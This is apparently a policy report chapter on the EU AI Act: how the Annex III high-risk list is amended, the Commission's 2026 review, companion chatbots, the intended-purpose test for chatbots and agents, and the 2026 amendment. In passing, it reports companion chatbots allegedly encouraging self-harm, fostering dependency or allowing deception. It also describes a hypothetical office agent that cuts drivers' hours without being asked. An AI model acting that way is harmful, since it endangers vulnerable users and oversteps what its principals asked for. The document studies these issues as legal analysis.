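The AI Act classifies models by a compute threshold and uses by Annex III, its list of stand-alone high-risk uses. The Commission can also amend this list by delegated act and must review it every year. Cabral (2025) notes in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the amending procedure has changed little since the proposal of April 2021. The Commission has now completed one review. In consultations that began in May 2025, a national government asked whether therapy chatbots should be on the list. In May 2026 the Commission decided to leave the list unchanged. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

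A chatbot that no entry on the list covers is an example of a missing use. This should be the easiest of the four mismatches to fix because it only requires a new entry, but the Commission can't add every entry it might want.

### How the list is built

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the 25 uses in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas.

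| Area heading | Listed uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the water or electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | 4 | Detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment and management of workers | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
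| Law enforcement | 5 | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Examining visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Helping a judge interpret the law |

The duties apply only to the uses listed under each heading, so a system can fit a heading without counting as high-risk. Tenant-screening software may be an example, because housing is an essential service but the closest entry concerns creditworthiness. A tool that scores an applicant's finances probably falls under that entry, but one that checks references from earlier landlords may not.

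Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it has no real influence on the decision. Cabral sets out the four situations in which this applies. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. It may improve finished human work, such as the wording of a recruiter's report. It may look for departures from past decisions without replacing human judgment, or it may prepare material for someone else to assess, such as translated documents. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, so a tool that ranks job applicants is very unlikely to qualify.

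Providers decide for themselves whether their products qualify. They must document their reasons and show them to authorities on request, but nobody has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale. This allows the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

Honest firms can also find classification hard. In March 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a study of 106 business AI systems under the draft law. The institute classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The sample was not representative, and legislators later rewrote parts of the list and the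 exceptions, so these figures do not show how many systems are high-risk today. They are early evidence that a closed list gives firms less certainty than one might expect.

### Who can change what

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the list, or modify one already on it, if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already listed.

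Eleven criteria guide that comparison, including how widely people use the system, how sensitive its data are, how far it acts without human control, and what harm it has already caused. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and how easily anyone could reverse the damage. It must take into account the system's benefits and any protection that other EU laws already provide.

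To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. This test is demanding because if the duties protect anyone, dropping them reduces protection a little, unless another law makes up the difference. A use that technology has made safer could therefore stay on the list for a long time, which is the milder form of the changed-risk mismatch.

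A delegated act is much quicker than ordinary legislation. Cabral cites a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval. For a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a text and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Under Article 97 they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the text but not rewrite it. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

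Article 112 sets the timetable for reviews:

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III | The Commission, by delegated act | Every year while it holds the power |
| Area headings in Annex III | Parliament and the Council, by legislation | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council, by legislation | Every year while the Commission holds the power |

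The Commission can also amend the exceptions in Article 6(3) by delegated act. This lets it narrow or widen the high-risk tier for uses already listed, but Cabral notes that it cannot add new uses this way.

### The first review

The European Commission published the first annual review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. For the review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), the Commission drew on the views of national governments, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

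Many of the governments that took part in the discussions saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They usually argued that the high-risk rules did not apply yet, so nobody could say how well the list worked. Two governments had concerns about particular uses. Besides therapy chatbots, the suggestions covered software for personalised learning and systems that help authorities decide who may have a driving licence, a firearm or a permit to handle explosives. The Commission found little evidence that either of these should be added to the list.

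The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil-society organisations. About 20% of respondents proposed new uses, broader entries or new headings. The Commission says that a substantial number thought the list adequate, but that group includes everyone who left the question blank. The consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, so those respondents may just have been interested in other topics.

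For evidence of harm, officials turned to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news stories. It held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, which officials sorted in stages:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Many were privacy violations or copyright disputes.
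- About 10% involved products that safety law covers, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- About 30% needed a closer look. Roughly two-thirds of these raised questions about prohibited practices, and one-third fell under the headings of Annex III.
- The rest were hypothetical, or were matters for the Act's transparency rules.

Based on these rounded shares, officials examined about 1,140 incidents closely, and about 380 of those, or a tenth of the original total, fell under the Annex III headings.

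Many of the 380 or so involved uses already on the list, such as scanning CVs or flagging people on housing benefit as possible fraudsters. Others seemed too mild to add. For example, the Commission reasoned that traffic offences detected by cameras, though a matter of law enforcement, are typically administrative and have less intrusive consequences than a criminal case. A "considerable number" fell under one of the list's headings without clearly matching any listed use. Many of these were political deepfakes, which belong under the heading on democratic processes.

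The Commission gives no figures for any of these groups, because the database's summaries were often too short for precise classification. Nobody knows how many harms came from unlisted uses, which would be the most useful number for deciding whether to amend the list.

News coverage is also a poor sample of the harms that Annex III is mostly about. Newspapers report fake videos of politicians but rarely the wrongful rejection of a tenant or job applicant. The incidents also came from all over the world, and the Commission acknowledges that the records are neither complete nor fully verified.

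The first stage of the sorting also kept only incidents that came under an existing heading or resembled a prohibited practice, and officials looked for gaps only among these. They had a legal reason for this, since the headings are not due for review until 2028. But the analysis could not have found a dangerous use in a new area, however often it appeared in the news.

When the Commission published all this, the newest incidents in it were almost a year old and the consultation had closed ten months earlier.

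The Commission left Annex III unchanged but will monitor several uses, including tenant screening, checks on who can get a phone or electricity contract, debt collection, and insurance other than life and health cover. It will also monitor infrastructure systems that aren't safety components, and companion and mental-support chatbots. It identified one clear gap in the list of prohibited practices, which did not cover systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Legislators have since banned such systems.

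### A companion chatbot under Article 7

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play the part of a friend or a romantic partner. They remember what a user has told them and are available at any hour. Self-help chatbots offer emotional support or something close to therapy. The two overlap, since people confide in both.

BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation, collects many reports of serious harm. In early 2023 the press reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate. Several American families have sued Character.AI over the suicides or attempted suicides of their children. Most of these accounts are allegations untested in court, and it is hard to separate a chatbot's influence from the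 troubles that led someone to it.

Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, overstates the case in complaining that therapy chatbots still fall entirely outside the high-risk tier despite documented deaths. A chatbot whose maker markets it for a specific mental-health condition is probably a medical device and has to meet the rules for those. One that reads emotions from a user's voice or face is already high-risk under the biometrics heading, but that heading does not cover one that only reads typed messages, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

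The worst products may also be illegal, since the Act prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. BEUC expects little from this ban because the idea of manipulation is vague and "significant harm" often leaves out psychological harm. The second objection is debatable, since Gasiola and colleagues read the Act's recitals as covering psychological health. Proof may be the bigger obstacle, because an authority would have to show that the chatbot's design was likely to cause the harm, even though the user may have been lonely or depressed before using it.

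The Commission accepts that most other self-help chatbots do not fall under any listed use. For these, the Act's main requirement is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Commission thinks this notice may reduce some of the risk, but people who download an AI companion generally already know that it is a machine.

Before the Commission can weigh the risk from chatbots, it needs a heading on the list that covers them. Critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement, migration and justice clearly don't. Education might cover a study companion that a school gives its pupils, and biometrics covers only chatbots that analyse faces or voices.

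The remaining heading, essential services, refers to the "enjoyment" of such services as well as access to them. Mental health care is surely essential, so a chatbot that a public health service offered to patients waiting for therapy could reasonably belong here, unlike a companion that a company sells as entertainment. All four uses now under this heading involve decisions about who gets something, such as a loan, a benefit or an ambulance, on what terms or how soon, and a companion makes no such decisions.

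The Commission said that most of these products match no current entry, but it did not say whether any heading could cover them. Given the wording of Annex III, a delegated act could probably cover some self-help chatbots but probably not AI companions in general.

If one of the list's headings did cover AI companions, several of the Article 7 criteria would favour listing them. Companions handle intimate information about health and sex, and many of their users are young. In 2025 the Italian data-protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for failings that included weak age checks. Under Article 7, damage to health never counts as easily reversible. Documented allegations can also count as evidence, so the Commission would not have to wait for a court to establish what caused a death.

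Another criterion is how widely people use these systems, and newer data are available than the Commission had. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, carried out in June 2026. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least once a week. Of those in that age group who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. These figures include ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, so they don't show how many children use dedicated companion apps. But they suggest that an entry limited to companion apps would miss much of the behavior that worries people.

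Other criteria weigh against adding companion apps to the list. Users can delete a companion app, at least in principle, whereas a job applicant cannot avoid the employer's software. Some lonely people probably benefit from the apps. The products also vary a great deal. The Sciences Po clinic tested three and found that Replika had strong guardrails but a design that fostered dependency, while Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content.

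The hardest part is deciding what to compare the risk with, because Article 7 does not say whether a new use has to match the least dangerous entry in Annex III, a typical one or the most dangerous. The list includes both software that watches for cheating in exams and software that helps officials assess asylum claims. An AI companion that encourages self-harm in even a few users seems at least as risky as exam monitoring, but it is much less clear whether it is as risky as software used in asylum decisions.

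There is no official method for calculating risk, and the choice of method could decide the result here too. If officials put severity first, a small number of suicides would count heavily. If they multiply severity by probability, they need to know what share of users suffer serious harm, and nobody has a reliable figure.

If a use fits none of the headings in Annex III, the Commission cannot list it, however dangerous it turns out to be. Cabral describes three ways around this. Legislators could amend the AI Act directly, but that risks reopening arguments about the rest of it. They could also add to Annex III through a separate law on the same subject, which is safer but still needs a full legislative procedure. The third way is to bring the product under safety legislation, though that makes little sense for much software.

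If the Commission waited for the review of headings in August 2028, and legislators then moved as quickly as they did on the Cybersecurity Act, a new heading would become law in early 2030. That would be seven years after the death in Belgium, not counting any time firms are given to comply.

However, the Commission can propose a law at any time, and it proposed one covering AI companions four months after deciding not to amend Annex III. In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, said that the EU still had no specific legal framework for companions. On 17 September, the Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, a bill to protect minors online. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots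 IA trop amicaux*.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes Article 14 of the bill, which covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and assess the risks before release. By default, a chatbot could not use a minor's earlier conversations except where safety required it. Without that exception, a chatbot could forget a child's suicidal thoughts overnight and miss the warning signs the next day.

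These duties suit the problem better than the high-risk tier would. High-risk systems need human oversight, and it is hard to see how anyone could oversee a teenager's private conversations without reading them. The bill also covers general chatbots, so it applies even if a provider doesn't call its product a companion. But Roeingh doubts that providers can predict when attachment will turn into dependency, since the harm may build up over months of messages that each look fine on their own.

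The bill's biggest limitation is that it would protect only minors. BEUC's cases include adults who suffered delusions or harmed themselves, but the new duties would not cover a chatbot that only adults can use. Parliament and the Council also have to agree to the bill before it can take effect.

### Too early or too slow

The Commission had good reasons to leave Annex III unchanged in May 2026. None of the duties for listed uses applied yet, and the Commission had not published its guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems. Once those guidelines are final, some of the suggested additions may already be covered. A new entry would also have given the public no legal protection until December 2027, when the duties attached to it would have started, although it would have given firms longer to prepare.

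The rules make it hard to remove an entry from Annex III, which is another reason to wait before adding one. Such an entry does poorly by Collingridge's standard that decisions should be easy to correct. Waiting was clearly sensible for personalised learning and driving licences, where the Commission found little evidence of harm.

The case for waiting is less convincing for companion chatbots. The Commission expects to know more once the high-risk rules apply and authorities start enforcing them, but the resulting evidence will mostly concern uses already on the list. Providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but makers of unlisted companion chatbots do not, so the rules could apply for years without producing much evidence about these products. The Commission has also asked national authorities to look out for systems that fall under one of the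 list's headings but match no entry. This should help with tenant screening and debt collection, but less with companion chatbots, which fall under no heading.

The comparative test also sets a stricter standard for new uses than for the original 25, which legislators chose by political judgment. A new use has to pose a "demonstrable and comparable risk", in the Commission's words. This makes some sense, because an executive body should have less freedom than a parliament. But two equally risky uses can end up in different tiers because one became common after 2024.

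Cabral would replace the closed list with a general test. Providers would assess how their systems affect fundamental rights, and any system that scored badly would be high-risk, whatever its field. Uses now in Annex III would be presumed high-risk unless the provider showed otherwise. He argues that this would be more predictable for business, since a firm could run the test early in development instead of worrying about what legislators might add later.

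Firms would be assessing their own products, and a company that sells AI companions has a strong incentive to conclude that they are harmless. The appliedAI figures support Cabral's doubts about how much certainty a list provides, but a test without a list might well leave even more firms unsure.

A smaller change would let the Commission add headings as well as uses. This would remove the main obstacle for AI companions, and Parliament and the Council could still object. But the EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and deciding which areas of life the high-risk rules should cover seems essential. There is therefore a legal reason to keep the headings closed, and a court might strike down a change that let the Commission add new ones.

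The second review was due in 2026, but no report had appeared by early December. The Commission had said it would coordinate data collection with national authorities before the review and pay particular attention to the uses it had flagged. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where companies and civil-society groups advise the Commission, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its work.

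## When one product has many uses: chatbots and agents under the intended-purpose test

Annex III has no entry for companion chatbots, but it has covered software that ranks job applicants since the first proposal in April 2021. A general chatbot can also rank applicants when a manager uploads their CVs, but it is high-risk only if its provider intended it for hiring.

Chatbots and agents with many uses fit poorly under a test based on intended purpose because they have no fixed purpose. Governments first tried to address this problem in the Council's draft of November 2021. The Commission addressed it in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The guidelines had been due by 2 February, and the Commission had not published a final version by early December. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

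### What counts as intended

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call on providers to describe all this unambiguously, and to list the settings if a system is meant for several.

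The provider classifies the system before selling it, and what customers do later doesn't affect the classification. In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission says that a system can be high-risk even if nobody uses it, and that under most entries it can't be high-risk unless its intended purpose includes a listed use. A CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk even before any employer buys it. If thousands of employers use a chatbot to rank CVs, the chatbot is still not high-risk as long as its maker never intended it for hiring.

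The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses that a provider could expect even though they fall outside the intended purpose. For example, the provider of a tool for ranking accountants can expect an employer to try it on lorry drivers. The provider of a high-risk system has to take such misuse into account when managing risks, but the misuse does not put a system in the high-risk tier.

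Misuse is usually easy to identify when a product has a single purpose. It is much harder to identify with a chatbot whose maker invites people to use it for any task, because almost no lawful use is clearly misuse.

### How a user becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

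The rule makes sense for a software company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment product and sells it. It is harsher on an employer that only uses the chatbot, because the employer would have to document and assess a system it did not build. Slovenia's 2021 draft had the same weakness.

Legislators eased the problem in 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help the new one by sharing enough technical documentation to check compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

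It is also unclear whether a user can change a system's purpose just by typing a request. The definition refers to the provider's intention, so one could argue that an employer who ignores that intention is misusing the product without changing its purpose. This reading would leave a large gap, because people can usually put a chatbot to a new use without altering it. An employer who regularly uses a chatbot to rank applicants has surely given it a new purpose, but it is less clear whether a manager who tries this once out of curiosity has done so.

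The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, wants the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may specify this.

### Paragraph 12

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission would consider a system with several purposes to be intended for high-risk uses too if the provider's contracts, usage policy, advertising or other materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This would apply particularly where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given the system's abilities.

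A disclaimer alone is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category. If the terms of service rule out high-risk uses but the provider's examples or product positioning promote them, the system is still high-risk. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep their systems from being classified as high-risk.

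The Act classifies whole systems rather than single conversations, so a chatbot that falls under paragraph 12 would be high-risk even for customers who only want help with a birthday message. From December 2027, its provider would need to meet all the high-risk requirements, even if no customer had ever used it for hiring.

### Two hundred applicants

Suppose a haulage company has 200 applicants for a job as depot manager. Its HR manager uploads their CVs to a general chatbot that the company already pays for and asks it to rank them. She reads the top 20 and invites six people to interview.

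This use is plainly on the list. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes that, under the draft, recruitment covers everything from finding candidates to signing a contract, including filtering and ranking candidates. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not cover systems that rank or score material for a human to assess, and the bar on profiling probably rules out the other exemptions.

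The manager's reading of 20 CVs does not change the system's risk tier. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty that applies to high-risk systems rather than a reason to exempt them. In this example, the manager's review would not have helped most of the applicants, because nobody opened the other 180 CVs.

Who has to carry out the provider's duties depends on what the chatbot company has written about its product.

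**The materials don't mention hiring.** The company advertises the chatbot as an assistant for all kinds of work. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, and the chatbot company is the provider. The haulage company is only a deployer, because the chatbot's purpose already includes hiring and so has not changed. A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions and have competent people oversee the system. A court that rejected paragraph 12 might instead hold that hiring is not part of the chatbot's purpose when the materials don't mention it. In that case the chatbot would not be high-risk when sold, and the haulage company would become the provider by using it for hiring.

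**The materials exclude hiring.** Suppose all the company's materials consistently exclude hiring and the other listed uses. If they excluded only hiring, the chatbot might still be high-risk because of another use, such as exam marking. With all the listed uses excluded, the chatbot is outside the high-risk tier when sold. The haulage company most likely changes the chatbot's purpose by ranking applicants with it, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot company probably does not have to help, because it clearly said that nobody should use its product this way. A haulage company can't realistically meet a provider's duties on its own, so its only sensible choice is to buy a proper recruitment tool or have its staff rank the applicants.

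**The terms exclude hiring but the advertising promotes it.** The terms of service forbid using the chatbot for recruitment, while a video on the company's website shows a recruiter sorting CVs with it. The chatbot is high-risk and the chatbot company is the provider. The haulage company may have broken its contract, but it is only a deployer under the Act. The answer would probably be the same without paragraph 12, because the Act's own definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials.

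| Chatbot company's materials | High-risk when sold? | Who is the provider for the ranking? | How secure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on hiring | Yes | The chatbot company | Depends on paragraph 12 |
| Exclude hiring throughout | No | The employer | Fairly secure, if using a chatbot can change its purpose |
| Exclude hiring in the terms, advertise it elsewhere | Yes | The chatbot company | Secure |

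A chatbot company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties will presumably exclude every listed use in everything it publishes, and perhaps sell a separate, compliant recruitment product. Job applicants would benefit if employers bought that product, but many employers would already have the general chatbot, which might still rank CVs for anyone who asked. Paragraph 12 covers how a provider describes its product and does not expressly require the product to refuse excluded tasks. An authority could reasonably doubt that an exclusion is coherent when the chatbot does the excluded task on request, and it would help if the Commission said so in the final text.

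Otherwise, paragraph 12 may mostly move the duties from chatbot companies to their customers, whose HR managers may never read the terms.

### Purpose or capability?

The Commission's consultation on the draft was due to last five weeks but stayed open until 23 July. Borak (2026) reported the next day, in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

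The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, made this case in the most detail. It argued in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two others would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose AI systems as a category. BSA wanted any customer who puts such a system to a high-risk use to count as the provider, since the original provider may be unable to see or control what customers do.

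In a sharper paper published in September, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA argued that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, and that paragraph 12 therefore turns the intended-purpose test into a "capability test".

This overstates what paragraph 12 requires. A provider can stay out of the high-risk tier by describing its system's limits clearly and consistently, without making high-risk uses technically impossible. Many general-purpose systems could therefore remain outside the tier.

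BSA's argument about foreseeability is stronger. The Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, and the Commission stresses in paragraph 10 that misuse lies outside the intended purpose. Yet two paragraphs later the Commission uses the same idea to bring a use inside the intended purpose, which is odd. The Commission could reply that foreseeability counts only where the provider has left a use open, and that a use the provider invites and never excludes is not a misuse. That reply is good for a product sold for any task, but weaker for one sold as a writing aid that can also rank people.

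In its September paper, BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. This would change less than BSA seems to expect, because the preceding sentence already states the rule that a system presented broadly, without consistent exclusions, is high-risk. The sentence BSA wants deleted only says where that rule applies "in particular". Granting BSA's July request for examples of contract terms that do work as exclusions would be more useful, because paragraph 12 has none.

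Limited visibility affects both sides. A chatbot company may not know that a haulage company is ranking applicants, but the haulage company knows far less about how a gap in someone's employment affects the chatbot's ranking. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry that the Act reduces but does not remove, since model providers have the expertise and resources while firms closer to the use understand the setting. Making either solely responsible would leave out necessary knowledge that the other holds. This is a reason to keep the original provider's duty to cooperate, and to be wary of letting it escape that duty with a sentence in its terms.

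According to CADE, CDT Europe, by contrast, objected that some examples in the Commission's draft wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk tier. It wanted more weight on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output while formally making the decision themselves. The HR manager who opened only the top 20 CVs is an example of this.

Paragraph 12 might not be in the final guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt them by the end of 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same date.

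### Agents that choose their own steps

A chatbot produces a ranking when a user asks for one. An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's files, and chooses each step itself. Its user may specify only the goal, so the agent may produce a ranking that nobody asked for.

Suppose the haulage company tells an office agent to fill the depot manager's job by Friday. The agent writes an advertisement, collects the replies, scores them, and books interviews with the six highest-scoring applicants. Nobody asked it to score anyone, but the intended-purpose test can still classify this use. Filling a job is recruitment, so the company has put the agent to a listed use, whichever steps the agent takes.

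The test works less well if the company asks the agent to reduce its overtime bill, and the agent reads the shift records, works out which drivers are slow, and gives them fewer hours. Evaluating workers' performance and allocating tasks according to their individual behaviour are listed uses. But the provider may have excluded all uses in employment, and the company asked only for lower costs, so neither of them chose these uses before the agent started on them.

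A disclaimer addressed to customers does little when the agent chooses the steps. The provider would have to build the exclusion into the product, for example by having the agent stop and ask before it evaluates a person. An agent can't recognise every listed use, but this would limit it more than a clause in the terms would.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such cases expose three assumptions behind the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that separate people or firms have clearly defined responsibilities for it. They think these assumptions may work for many conventional systems but are "brittle" for agents.

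One of their examples is a vending machine in Anthropic's office that the company's model Claude ran in 2025. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It found out what employees wanted and where to buy it, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system gave away a PlayStation, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

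The stated purpose was the same in both places, and only the setting and the people had changed. This is some evidence that risks are not stable, although it comes from a couple of informal trials, and models have improved a great deal since then and may no longer make such mistakes. But greater ability does not solve the classification problem, because an agent that can finish more kinds of task has more ways to reach a listed use that nobody mentioned.

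The example also shows that an agent's risk tier does not depend on how well it performs. Running a vending machine is not a listed use, so even an agent that does it very badly is outside the high-risk tier.

Some of the high-risk duties would fit agents badly even if their classification were certain. For instance, providers must declare how accurate their systems are. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this suits a credit-scoring model, whose predictions people can compare with what borrowers did, but many tasks that agents perform have no single correct result. Human oversight is also a poor fit, because people use agents mainly to avoid having to watch the work.

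### Several agents at once

Firms often link several agents. One might copy details from CVs into a table, a second compare each row with the job description, and a third write to the best candidates. Taken alone, the first agent's work is close to clerical, so it could qualify for an exemption.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft prevents a provider from escaping the high-risk tier by splitting a product into several AI systems. If the systems have a combined purpose, or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose". Separable parts, such as an agent that only books meeting rooms, can stay outside the combined system.

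BSA objects that the maker of a harmless component could acquire high-risk duties because another company built it into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 doesn't quite establish this, because it classifies the combination without specifying who its provider is. Article 25 suggests that the provider is whoever assembled it, and the Commission could remove the concern by confirming this.

The word "intended" creates more problems. When a recruitment firm connects three agents, it has decided what they are for. But an employer's agent might find a reference-checking agent on the internet and consult it without being told to. The two would together influence a hiring decision, even though no one had configured them as a system or planned the combination. Paragraph 75 doesn't address this case, and a rule based on intention may not be able to.

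### The case that the Act already covers agents

Others think the existing law is adequate. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment, which describes an agent quite well. In an answer that Gardhouse and colleagues quote, the Commission says that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and is an AI system because it usually has an interface.

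Lawyers have also welcomed the draft's treatment of linked systems. One quoted by Pinsent Masons calls it a "particularly helpful signal" because agentic AI is becoming so common. Freshfields concludes that companies cannot avoid the high-risk rules by using agents or modular designs.

The Act's second classification also applies to agents. If an agent runs on a systemic-risk model, the EU's code of practice asks the model's developer to test how the model behaves with tools and inside larger systems. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

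These arguments establish that the Act applies to agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues accept for most agents, but not that it puts them in the right tier. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, so an agent can be an AI system and still face very few of them. The four risks in the code are also very different from the harm to the driver who lost his hours. His protection depends on the intended-purpose test, the part of the Act that fits agents worst.

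Officials seem aware of some of this. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum considered two subjects for its future work, AI companions and AI agents.

### Updating a law by reinterpreting it

Paragraph 12 changes how the Act applies to chatbots without amending it. The Commission can amend the list of uses by delegated act, but it cannot amend the definition of intended purpose that way. Without new legislation, it can therefore adjust the intended-purpose test only by reinterpreting the definition, and neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve the new interpretation.

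Guidance should also be the fastest method, but it has not been fast so far. The Commission began consulting on classification in June 2025, held workshops that December, and published its draft 15 weeks after the deadline. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had signalled a delay a week before the deadline, saying the guidance needed to provide legal certainty. If the final version appears at the end of 2026, the process will have taken almost 19 months, about as long as the amendment to the Cybersecurity Act took. Later revisions may be quicker, since the Commission says it may update its examples over time.

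Like the guidelines on general-purpose models, these guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them, so a provider that ignores them will probably have to defend its position. But to penalise a provider, an authority has to show that the provider broke the Act, not merely that it departed from paragraph 12.

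A chatbot company could challenge such a decision in a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. Since the duties start only in December 2027, a ruling before 2029 seems unlikely.

Paragraph 12 would probably survive a challenge where a provider advertises a use that it also excludes. The case is harder when the provider doesn't mention the use at all. A company that sells a product for every kind of work has arguably specified hiring too, which supports the Commission's position. But the definition refers to uses that the provider has "specified", and Article 25 implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until somebody repurposes them.

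The Act's legislative history may also weaken the Commission's position. Paragraph 12 brings back a rule close to the Council's of December 2022, which legislators dropped in favour of the chapter on general-purpose models. A company's lawyers would surely object that the Commission should not use guidelines to introduce a rule the Council could not get into the law.

If the Court rejected paragraph 12 for silent providers, chatbot companies that had paid for conformity assessments would have wasted some money. Employers would be worse off, because those that had followed the guidelines in treating the chatbot company as the provider and themselves as deployers could discover that they had been providers of high-risk systems and had done none of the required work.

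## The EU's 2026 amendment: later dates and a new ban

The Commission can reinterpret the AI Act on its own, but changing most of its wording requires the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 19 November 2025, called for simplifying parts of the Act and delaying the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The final text, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

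The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. The delay fixes none of the four mismatches, because the reasons for it had nothing to do with what AI can do. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. This ban adds a use that was missing from the law. Legislators were responding to a scandal caused by a general chatbot, so they also had to write a rule for products with no fixed purpose.

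| Step | Later dates for high-risk duties | New ban |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Standards bodies miss their first deadline, April 2025 | Grok scandal, around New Year 2026 |
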